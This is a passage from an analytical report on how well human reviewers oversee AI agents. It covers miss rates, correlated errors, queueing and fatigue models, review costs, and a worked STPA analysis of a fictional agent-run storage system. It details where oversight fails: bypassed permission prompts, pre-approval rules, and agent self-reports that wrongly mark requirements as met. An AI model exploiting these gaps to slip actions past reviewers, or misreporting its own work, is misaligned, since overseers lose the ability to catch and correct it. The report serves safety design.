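The participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an organisation can't find its weak approvals by asking reviewers how sure they were. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so making reviewers take longer would not necessarily help.

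A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task whose tests had failed, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure. But it fits the research on rare targets, in which people look less thoroughly when they seldom find anything.

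Four of every six tasks in this experiment began with defective code. Reviewers at work usually see far fewer bad actions, and that rarity would tend to raise their miss rate above the one found here. But some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

### Work that looks reasonable

People also miss errors because the agent's work seems sensible. Mitchell and colleagues describe automation bias as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Approval prompts always show the decision first, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

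In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues examined whether a better record of an agent's work would help. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an AI system that browses the web for its user and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

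In the second study, the researchers designed three kinds of summary and asked participants whether an agent's finished answers were correct. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different questions, so the differences may partly reflect how hard those questions were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows sensible steps but not whether the agent carried them out correctly.

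The third study compared the ordinary record with a new display that linked the checklist to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference of two answers out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each group of answers imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The improvement came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

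With the new display, participants who correctly rejected an answer took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But participants were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with their average confidence rating rising from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

One likely reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account. When the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display marked that requirement as complete. The summary and the record could then both mislead a reviewer because of the same error, which is a common-cause failure.

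### Where reviewers do better

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This figure alone does not show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were safe. The planted-command study is stronger evidence of a problem because everyone agreed on which request was dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Plans are probably easier to judge because they describe what the agent intends to do in terms of the user's goal, while a permission prompt may show only one technical command. There are also far fewer plans to read. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

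The contrast still suggests that reviewers can be more useful when they see a few substantial decisions rather than hundreds of small ones. Many users have already reduced the number of small decisions they review. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypassed permission prompts, so a reviewer may never see a dangerous command in those sessions.

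Reviewers also catch more when they know the work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that a reviewer needs to understand the task more than the tool.

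Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but when they did check, they recognised the defect more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice or suspicion. One participant said the results made them think there might be a trap in the questions.

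In the screening study, radiologists found many more cancers when cancer was common among the images, so they had the skill to recognise cancers that the service missed in everyday work. A miss rate depends on the conditions of review as well as on the reviewer. An organisation may be able to lower it by changing what it sends to reviewers, how often it asks them and whether they learn from their mistakes.

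### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

Two reviewers who each miss 25% of dangerous actions will usually both miss more than 6.25% of them (25% of 25%), because an action that is hard for one person to judge tends to be hard for the next. The 6.25% figure is correct only if the second reviewer is as likely to catch an action that the first one missed as any other.

The programming study gives an idea of how much this matters. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Suppose that half of all defects are like the first and half like the second. A single reviewer then misses 25% of the easy ones and 92% of the hard ones, or 58.5% on average. Two independent misses would occur together 34% of the time (58.5% of 58.5%). But two reviewers who never speak to each other will both miss 6% of the easy defects and 85% of the hard ones, which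 comes to 45% overall. In general:

chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases

The second term is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Even checks as different as a person and a classifier miss the same commands more often than they would if their misses were independent. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, or six of 116. If the misses had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, and about 100 commands would have got past both checks instead of 110.

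Two reviewers who know about each other may give less protection than one who knows that nobody else will look. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) examined two-person checks in high-hazard industries, drawing partly on their own work for a British nuclear operator. They found that the checks had become habitual, that each person relied on the other to spot mistakes, and that people hesitated to challenge someone senior.

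Nuclear safety analysts have long tried to include in their calculations the way one human failure can make the next more likely. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, gave engineers a method for estimating human error that allows for this dependence. In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a newer model of how a first failure changes the situation in which people act next. For example, if the first reviewer wrongly marks a request as routine, the second starts out believing it is routine.

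Hospitals face the same problem when two nurses check a dose of medicine. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) distinguishes an independent check, in which the second person doesn't know the first person's answer, from a primed check, in which they do. The second person catches fewer errors in a primed check. An approval screen that shows "already approved by" and a colleague's name makes the second review a primed check.

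Independent checks are difficult to maintain. In focus groups that Human Reliability describes, intensive-care nurses said the ward's layout made it hard to find a second person and routine made people complacent. There is also little evidence that double checks work. Watson and Sides cite a 2012 systematic review that found too little evidence to support or reject double-checking of medicines, and they found no studies showing how well the nuclear industry's versions work.

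### Judging several agents at once

In the experiments with AI systems, people judged a single command, function or answer. None measured how often trained reviewers recognise that several agents' actions, each acceptable alone, will be harmful together. They also do not give the miss rate of professional reviewers who do this work every day, rarely see real dangers and are responsible for the result.

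Dangerous actions are likely to be harder for reviewers to catch when many AI components interact. Mitchell and colleagues point out that when some components plan, others act and others evaluate, their exchanges can obscure important information before a person sees any output. Agents can also fail to pass on information or to ask for it. The reviewer then has to notice that information is missing, which is harder than noticing a strange command.

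Predicting an action's consequence also becomes harder, because the request may not contain the fact that matters, as with the deletion in the AWS outage. Better training might help reviewers ask for that fact, but only if the system can show what its other components are doing and the action can be delayed until reviewers have an answer.

A useful experiment would give trained reviewers a stream of mostly safe actions from several agents and occasionally include a harmful combination, such as payments that are each within an agent's limit but together exceed the company's limit. It would record false alarms as well as misses, and vary how much of the other agents' work reviewers could see. That would show whether reviewers miss harmful combinations because of inattention or because they lack information.

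## What human review costs

Reviewers seem to do better when they see a few substantial decisions, but in a large system the number of agents and the escalation rules determine how many they see. The reviewer-hours of work that arrive each hour are:

actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose 200 agents each take 15 consequential actions an hour, the system escalates 5% of them, and each review takes 3 minutes. Reviewers then receive 150 requests an hour, which take 7.5 hours to review. If reviewers spend 80% of their time reviewing, the company needs 7.5 ÷ 0.8 = 9.4 of them, so 10 on duty at a time. Covering every hour of the week takes 42 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

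Three minutes per request may be too short. Participants who caught a silent defect in the coding experiment took 10.8 minutes on average, including repairs. At that pace, the same 150 requests would need 34 reviewers.

### Why waiting times rise so steeply

A team with enough reviewers for the average load will still have a queue at times, because requests arrive unevenly. Reviewers can't use quiet periods to work on requests that haven't arrived. After a burst, they can clear the backlog only with the capacity that new requests don't use, which shrinks to almost nothing as utilisation approaches 100%.

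*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies a standard queueing model to escalations. The model assumes that requests arrive at random, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that any reviewer can take any request. The average wait is:

W = P × s ÷ (c − a)

Here c is the number of reviewers, a is the reviewer-hours of work arriving each hour, s is the average review time, and P is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a request arrives. In the example, P is about 31% and c − a is 2.5, so the average wait is 22 seconds. In the next table, the number of agents increases while the number of reviewers stays at ten.

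| Agents | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 22 seconds |
| 240 | 90% | 2 minutes |
| 260 | 97.5% | 11 minutes |
| 264 | 99% | 29 minutes |
| 400 | 150% | Grows without limit |

The first 40 extra agents add less than two minutes to the wait, while going from 260 to 264 agents adds 18 minutes. A company that adds agents gradually may therefore get little warning before its review process stops working.

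If the number of agents doubles to 400, reviewers receive 300 requests an hour and can handle 200, so the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 800 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about four hours.

Eighteen reviewers, less than double the current number, would bring the average wait back to 22 seconds, because a larger team handles bursts of requests more easily. But this assumes that twice as many agents produce only twice as many requests. Doubling the agents also creates about four times as many pairs that could conflict. If the added conflicts raise the share escalated from 5% to 10%, the work rises to 30 reviewer-hours an hour.

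Requests from agents probably also arrive less evenly than the model assumes, since one shared fault can make many agents ask for help at once. A common approximation for a single reviewer multiplies the wait by:

(v² + w²) ÷ 2

Here v is the standard deviation of the time between requests divided by its average, and w is the same ratio for review times. Both equal 1 in the basic model. If bursts raise v to 2, the average wait becomes 2.5 times as long even if the number of requests stays the same.

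A request can also go out of date while it waits, as the slow Enactor's check did in the AWS outage. A reviewer who approves a half-hour-old request takes a similar risk if other agents have kept working.

According to *SARC*, escalation is ineffective when the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone can still undo the action. The company must then add reviewers, escalate less, block that type of action or treat an unanswered request as refused. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. They suggest slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when requests exceed that limit. This protects the quality of review but reduces output. A company with ten reviewers that had doubled its agents would have to pause about half of them to return to its old waiting time.

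### What companies pay

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models escalation mathematically, separates the labour cost of a review from the cost of delay, which rises faster and faster as the queue grows. Published cost estimates mostly cover the labour.

In the best-known estimate, from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable running costs of an agent doing a customer service task in banking, while payments for using the AI model are often only 20–25%. On those figures, halving the cost of review would cut variable costs by at least 35%, compared with at most 12.5% from halving the price of the model.

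McKinsey presents the cost percentages as its own analysis and doesn't explain how it arrived at them. They exclude fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, and wouldn't suit a task like writing code, where the model itself costs much more. For customer onboarding at a bank, McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10–20% of runs. If the cost percentages also applied there, one review would cost roughly 14 to 38 times as much as the model's work on one run.

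Automation can still save money when people review its work. In McKinsey's illustration, the total cost of onboarding a bank customer falls from $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams providing human oversight. But McKinsey gives no miss rate, so readers can't tell how much safety the bank gets for what it spends on review.

The amount of review also depends on how well an agent recognises its own mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Scale AI, compared 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In a typical audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence rating, and any verdict below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician.

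The researchers chose that level using half the cases and tested it on the other half. They aimed for at least 76% of final verdicts to be correct. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

Reliability here is a weighted average:

(share accepted × share of those correct) + (share reviewed × share reviewers get right)

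The published results imply that about 84% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts accepted without review were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's confidence ratings better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, so clinicians spent less time on cases that didn't need review. If each review cost $20, this would save $1.92 per audit, so a company could pay up to that much more per audit for Sonnet 5.

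The two systems met the same target, but their estimated reliability differed, at 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4, because the researchers built in a safety margin and each system could use only the confidence levels it reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

No clinician reviewed any of these cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would have needed reviewers who were right about 81% of the time. Under the 90% assumption, even reviewing every case can't raise reliability above 90%. With a target of 85%, humans would have had to review more than 90% of cases for every system, so the agent would save them little work.

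### When output grows faster than review

Code review shows what a company may do when its reviewers cannot keep up. Developers submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues traditionally read before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

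Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company handled the extra volume largely by reviewing a smaller share of it:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
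| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares suggest that the total number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

Waiting times followed the pattern queueing theory predicts. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took roughly 63 hours or more from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests came closer to its earlier level, but only because more changes bypassed detailed human review.

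He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The number of problems can also grow while the share stays stable, and reversals per developer did rise to about 1.4 times their earlier level.

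The company had unusually generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may not see the same growth in output. It is also unclear whether automated review relieves the remaining human reviewers. A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found no support for the idea that using AI to review code removes the difficulty of handling more of it. Its interviews suggest that developers may turn to AI review because they already have too much code to read.

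### A reviewer who tires

The queueing calculation treats a reviewer's hundredth decision as being as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse. An automated check scores each action for risk and escalates those above a threshold. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C reviews, and after that the chance of catching one at review number ℓ is:

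r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the chance at the 50th review is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 0.5. It falls to the minimum of 0.2 at the 65th review and stays there.

Escalating more actions now has two effects. Fewer dangerous actions get past the automated check, but each safe action in the queue uses up attention that a later dangerous one will need. Turan simulated different thresholds on 125 actions by coding agents and counted the dangerous actions that ran anyway:

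| C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two thirds of the actions. However, this result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from real people. Anthropic's testers refused fewer planted commands late in their sessions, which is consistent with some decline but can't confirm the curve's shape. The formula also leaves out recovery, so breaks have no effect.

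The data are just as limited, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labelled all 125 alone. Three AI personas that labelled the same actions agreed only moderately with one another, and their majority verdict matched Turan's label 74% of the time. Turan classed 83 of the actions, or 66%, as needing approval or blocking. Even a perfect check would escalate these, so the best escalation shares of 64–72% probably depend heavily on the mix of actions. If only 2% were dangerous, the best share could be far lower.

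The model is more useful as a warning about staffing. In the example with 200 agents, ten reviewers may be enough to keep the queue short, with each handling 15 requests an hour. But with C = 25, their reliability would start to fall after an hour and 40 minutes, drop to 0.5 after three hours and 20 minutes, and average about 0.5 over an eight-hour shift. Keeping everyone within their first 25 reviews would take 48 reviewers per shift instead of ten, each spending only 75 minutes on reviews.

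### The cost of too little review

Cutting review saves money only if the resulting mistakes cost little. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to escalating a safe action, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that should have been blocked. With these penalties and a reviewer who never tires or makes mistakes, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio, and a lower one would favour fewer escalations.

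*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a queueing model of work that AI drafts and people check, in which an error that escapes review can return to the same team later as rework. Shortening each review from three minutes to two would save a team of ten reviewers 2.5 hours of work per hour. But if this led to three extra mistakes an hour, each taking an hour to repair, the rework would take more time than the shorter reviews saved.

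Without a person watching, agents can also overlook signs that something has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer could in principle have stepped in during those runs, about 60 in all. There was often time to do so, because the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run and its visible result came much later.

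Those figures make review look easier than it would be. An AI model did the annotation, and it knew that every run had failed, whereas a reviewer would not know whether a run was going to fail. Wang and colleagues did not examine successful runs, which may contain just as many apparent contradictions, so investigating every contradiction could produce a high false alarm rate. Still, waiting for the failure and then resetting the agent would often not have worked, because restoring the agent's own state to the point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

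A company can compare the two sides by estimating what it pays for each dangerous action its reviewers stop:

cost per review ÷ (share of escalated actions that are dangerous × (1 − miss rate))

If ten reviewers cost $60 an hour each and together handle 150 requests an hour, each review costs $4. If 2% of the escalated actions are dangerous and reviewers miss 25% of those, the company pays about $267 for each dangerous action it stops, which is cheap if the alternative is losing a customer database. With the 86.4% miss rate of Anthropic's testers, it pays about $1,470, and most of the dangerous actions still run.

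## STAMP and STPA step by step

A company that designs a danger out of its system does not have to pay reviewers to catch it. To design out emergent unsafe actions, engineers must find harmful interactions between components before the system runs, even though every component may have passed its own tests. STAMP, Nancy Leveson's explanation of accidents, describes what engineers should look for, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding it. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise starting the analysis before engineers settle the design. They cite a 1984 claim that engineers make 70–90% of safety-related design decisions while a system is still a concept.

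### Safety as a control problem

In STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system, not of any single part. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Navy pilot who was helping to ferry missiles. In a planned test, he aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software chose a live missile in a better position. The pilot followed the test plan and the software worked as designed, but apparently nobody knew it could switch missiles.

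*Engineering a Safer World* builds STAMP on safety constraints, hierarchical control and process models. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must always satisfy to avoid a hazard, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. In STAMP, an accident happens because the system did not enforce a constraint. A broken part can cause this failure, but so can a missing rule or a command based on outdated information.

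Controllers, which can be people, programs or organisations, enforce the constraints. Each gives commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the results. Air traffic controllers direct flight crews, crews direct the aircraft's automation, and the automation operates the brakes. Higher up, airline managers and regulators exercise control through procedures, budgets and law.

The upper levels matter because lower components cannot enforce some constraints on their own. If every airline chose its own arrival times, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 p.m. No crew could solve this by flying well, but air traffic control can spread out the arrivals.

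A process model is a controller's representation of the state of the process it controls. In an automated controller, this may be only a few stored values. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system involved at Überlingen, starts up with values that are correct for an aircraft on the ground. Pilots can restart it in flight, when those values may be wrong. A controller with a wrong process model can give a dangerous command even though it is working normally, so engineers need to examine what each controller's process model contains and how the controller would detect an error in it.

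### The difference from a chain of events

Most safety engineering tools are 50–70 years old, according to Leveson, and many describe an accident as a chain of events. In one of the handbook's examples, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal gives way under pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can break this chain at any point, for example by using thicker metal or keeping people away from the tank.

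A fault tree combines such chains in a diagram. Analysts put the accident at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events that are each enough on their own, and an AND gate joins events that must all happen, such as weak metal and high pressure. If the events under an AND gate are independent, analysts can multiply their probabilities to get the probability that they all happen.

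This works well for equipment with known failure rates, but Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random in the way the calculation requires. Even for hardware, the result can be badly wrong. The maker of one airliner's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunction also cut power to the valves that should have carried the smoke away, so they stopped working.

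Chains of events also represent feedback loops poorly, such as the one in the flash crash, where selling and trading volume each affected the other.

The Swiss cheese model, associated with the psychologist James Reason, represents a system's defences as slices of cheese and their weaknesses as holes. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. The model is useful for showing how several small lapses can add up to a disaster, and the slices can include management as well as equipment. It encourages people to add defences or fix weaknesses in existing ones.

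Leveson and Thomas consider the model essentially equivalent to a chain of events. It fits the loss of Mars Polar Lander awkwardly, because the lander's check for faulty sensors worked as designed.

STPA and fault tree analysis differ partly in emphasis. Analysts can put a design error in a fault tree, and the experts who reviewed the Mars lander included a premature touchdown signal in theirs. But building a fault tree does not prompt analysts to ask what a working component will do with misleading information. STAMP also covers chains of failures, as a special case. However, STPA does not give the probability of an accident, so a company cannot use it alone to show that a risk is below a numerical limit.

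### Step 1: losses and hazards

The following system is fictional. A company keeps its customers' files on volumes, which are virtual disks that servers can attach and detach. Three agents and a person look after them:

- The cleanup agent saves money by deleting unused volumes. It proposes any volume that has been detached for three days.
- The migration agent moves volumes to newer servers. It locks each volume so that no second migration can start, then detaches it until the move is finished. No other component reads the lock.
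- The backup agent copies attached volumes every night and confirms that the copies are complete.
- The reviewer approves or refuses each deletion that the cleanup agent proposes.

Analysts begin by asking the people with a stake in the system which losses they cannot accept. This company names one:

L-1: permanent loss of customer data.

They then look for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst environment, and it should be something that designers can control. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, so their hazard is a release of radioactive material, whichever way it blows. The storage company cannot control whether customers keep copies of their own, so it has to assume that they don't. Its hazard is:

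H-1: the storage system deletes the company's only copy of customer data [L-1].

The hazard refers to the whole storage system. "The cleanup agent malfunctions" is a possible cause of the hazard, and starting the analysis from it would lead analysts away from accidents in which the agent works properly. Reversing the hazard gives the first safety constraint: the storage system must not delete the company's only copy of customer data.

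Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a solution into a constraint at this stage. If the company had started with the constraint "a person must approve every deletion", it would have chosen its safeguard before working out what that person had to prevent.

### Step 2: the control structure

The control structure is a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. Commands point down and feedback points up. In the storage system, the reviewer is above the cleanup agent, and the three agents are side by side above the storage platform, the software that holds the volumes. A table can contain the same information:

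| Controller | Commands | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Approve, refuse | The volume's name, time since last use, monthly saving and a "backup confirmed" label |
| Cleanup agent | Delete | Whether the volume is attached, when a server last used it, and the same label |
| Migration agent | Lock, detach, attach, release lock | The progress of each move |
| Backup agent | Copy | Whether the copy matches the original |

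The diagram shows functions, so it leaves out cables, networks and other physical details unless they turn out to matter. Including a command in the diagram does not imply that it will be followed. An arrow labelled "refuse" means that the reviewer can refuse a deletion, and the analyst examines in later steps whether the cleanup agent would stop.

Analysts can check the structure by identifying which facts each controller needs to meet its responsibility, and then which feedback supplies them. The cleanup agent is responsible for deleting only unused volumes, so it needs information about whether anyone will use a volume again. It receives feedback only on whether the volume is attached and when a server last used it. The reviewer needs the same information and has no better source.

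The table shows that no information goes from the migration agent to anyone who decides about deletions. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the control structure is sometimes enough to make such flaws obvious. A company could find this one before writing any code for the agents.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Analysts take each command in turn and ask how it could be dangerous if the controller withheld it, gave it, mistimed it, or continued it for the wrong length of time. For "delete" and "approve", the results include:

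| How the command is unsafe | Cleanup agent: delete | Reviewer: approve |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not delete an unused volume when storage is nearly full [H-2] | Does not approve deleting an unused volume when storage is nearly full [H-2] |
| Given | Deletes a volume that holds the only copy of customer data [H-1] | Approves deleting a volume that holds the only copy of customer data [H-1] |
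| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Deletes a volume before the backup agent has copied its latest data [H-1] | Approves a deletion before the migration agent has reattached the volume and the backup agent has copied its latest data [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Keeps working through a batch after a volume in it has received new data that exists nowhere else [H-1] | Leaves a standing approval in force after a volume it covers has received such data [H-1] |

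The first row exposed a hazard that step 1 had missed. Keeping a volume can't delete anything, so a failure to delete has no connection with H-1. But if unused volumes fill the storage, customers' new data has nowhere to go. The analysts therefore go back and add:

H-2: the storage system has no room for new customer data or its copies [L-1].

The last row applies only to commands that have a duration, such as a batch of deletions or a rule that approves certain actions in advance, and not to a single deletion or approval. Many users of Claude Code had written such rules, so this row is worth filling in even when each approval appears to be a single click.

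Each entry must describe the true state of the system. "Deletes a volume that it wrongly believes is unused" would be a mistake, because it mixes the unsafe command with one possible reason for it. Analysts would then tend to overlook other reasons, such as the component confusing two volumes with similar names.

Unsafe actions stay in the table even when a safeguard could stop them, because STPA assumes the worst case. For the cleanup agent's unsafe deletions, which a reviewer has to approve, the worst case is that the reviewer approves them. This assumption is sensible because reviewers often miss dangerous actions.

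According to Leveson and Thomas, the four types are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits one of them. Analysts must still think of the contexts themselves, so a team that didn't know about the migration agent could fill in every row and miss the most important danger.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action or a hazard could come about. Analysts ask why a controller would give an unsafe command, and how a safe command could go wrong after the controller gives it. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has failed, its decision rule is poor, its process model is wrong, or another controller gave it a bad command.

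Suppose that on Monday afternoon the migration agent detaches volume 12, which holds customer data written since Sunday night's backup. The volume is part of a large batch that will take until Friday to move. On Thursday the cleanup agent finds that no server has used volume 12 for three days. It treats the detached volume as unused and proposes deleting it.

The cleanup agent received correct feedback, but its rule led it to the wrong conclusion. The rule had worked well when the only detached volumes came from retired servers. It became dangerous when the company added the migration agent, even though nobody had changed the cleanup agent. In STPA, analysts consider decision rules that become inadequate as the system changes, which is especially useful when a company keeps adding components.

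The reviewer then receives the request. The screen shows that no server has used volume 12 for three days, that deleting it would save $90 a month, and that the backup agent has confirmed a copy. It doesn't show the migration or the date of the copy, which was made on Sunday. The reviewer approves the deletion, which destroys Monday's data.

A fault tree could greatly underestimate this risk. Suppose the analysts estimate that the cleanup agent wrongly selects one volume in 1,000, and that one volume in 1,000 contains data with no copy. If they treat these events as independent, they get a probability of one in a million. But a long migration causes both, because a detached volume looks unused and the backup agent cannot copy it. If a long migration leaves one volume in 1,000 detached, the true probability is close to one in 1,000.

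Two correct requests can also cause the loss together. Volumes 20 and 31 hold the same customer's data, and both have been detached for three days. The reviewer approves deleting volume 20 because volume 31 is labeled as a confirmed copy, then approves deleting volume 31 because volume 20 has the same label. Both labels were accurate when the reviewer read them, but the two deletions leave no copy of the data.

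A command can also be safe when the controller gives it but dangerous by the time it takes effect. The reviewer correctly approves deleting an empty volume, but the storage platform is busy and queues the command. Before the command runs, a server attaches the volume and a customer saves files to it. The platform then deletes the volume and the customer's files with it.

Leveson and Thomas describe a fatal accident with the same pattern. A maintenance worker on a military aircraft used a mechanical interlock to keep the bomb bay door open while he worked in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but it stayed open. When the worker released the interlock several hours later, the command took effect and the door closed, killing him.

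To include deliberate attacks, analysts ask how someone could cause the same scenarios on purpose. For example, an attacker might forge a backup confirmation or delay the message that a volume is back in use.

A common mistake is to list single causes, such as "missing feedback" or "slow command", instead of writing out what happens. Such a list would miss the danger in this system, which comes from an ordinary migration, a reasonable cleanup rule and an undated backup label acting together. Beginners can also get stuck at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, meant to give them more guidance and make gaps easier to find.

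### The reviewer as a controller

STPA analyses the reviewer in the same way as the agents. The reviewer gives commands, has a way of choosing them, and has a process model, which Leveson and Thomas call a mental model when the controller is a person. If a scenario involves the reviewer approving the deletion by mistake, analysts must therefore also explain why approving it seemed right to the reviewer.

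The handbook's detailed model of a human controller includes beliefs about the process, the automation, the other controllers and the environment. To judge the request for volume 12, the reviewer needs to know:

- whether the volume contains data that no copy has;
- what the cleanup agent counts as "unused";
- whether the migration agent is working on the volume;
- whether the customer is likely to need it soon.

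The request screen does not show enough to answer any of these questions fully. A more alert reviewer would see the same screen and probably make the same decision, so shorter shifts or stricter instructions would not remove this danger. Those measures could help if the screen showed the migration and a tired reviewer overlooked it.

The handbook describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals didn't break in the real aircraft. The simulator did not show the aircraft's nose dipping slightly as it stopped, and without this cue, pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The best solution was to correct the software, rather than buy stronger pedals or train the pilots to press more gently.

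Human controllers can also get information from outside the official display. A pilot can look out the window, and a plant operator may be able to walk over to a valve to see whether it is open. A reviewer could open the migration agent's log or telephone the team that runs it. This makes people more flexible than a fixed rule, but a company can't rely on that flexibility if the reviewer has three minutes per request and no reason to suspect a migration.

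People also update their beliefs when they give a command. After refusing a deletion, the reviewer may assume that the volume is safe, but the cleanup agent might propose the deletion again the next day to a colleague who doesn't know about the refusal. Engineers can check a program for the assumption that every command succeeds, but that assumption is harder to rule out in people, so the system should show the reviewer what happened after each decision.

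The same analysis applies further up the hierarchy. A manager who sets the reviewer's workload may see the storage bill every month but learn of a wrong approval only when a customer asks for missing data. The manager could then reasonably conclude that faster review saves money and causes no harm.

### From scenarios to safety constraints

The scenarios show what the system needs to enforce. The analysts can derive these constraints:

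| Safety constraint | Scenario it addresses |
|---|---|
| The platform must not delete a volume unless another verified copy contains its latest data. | The backup label refers to Sunday's copy. |
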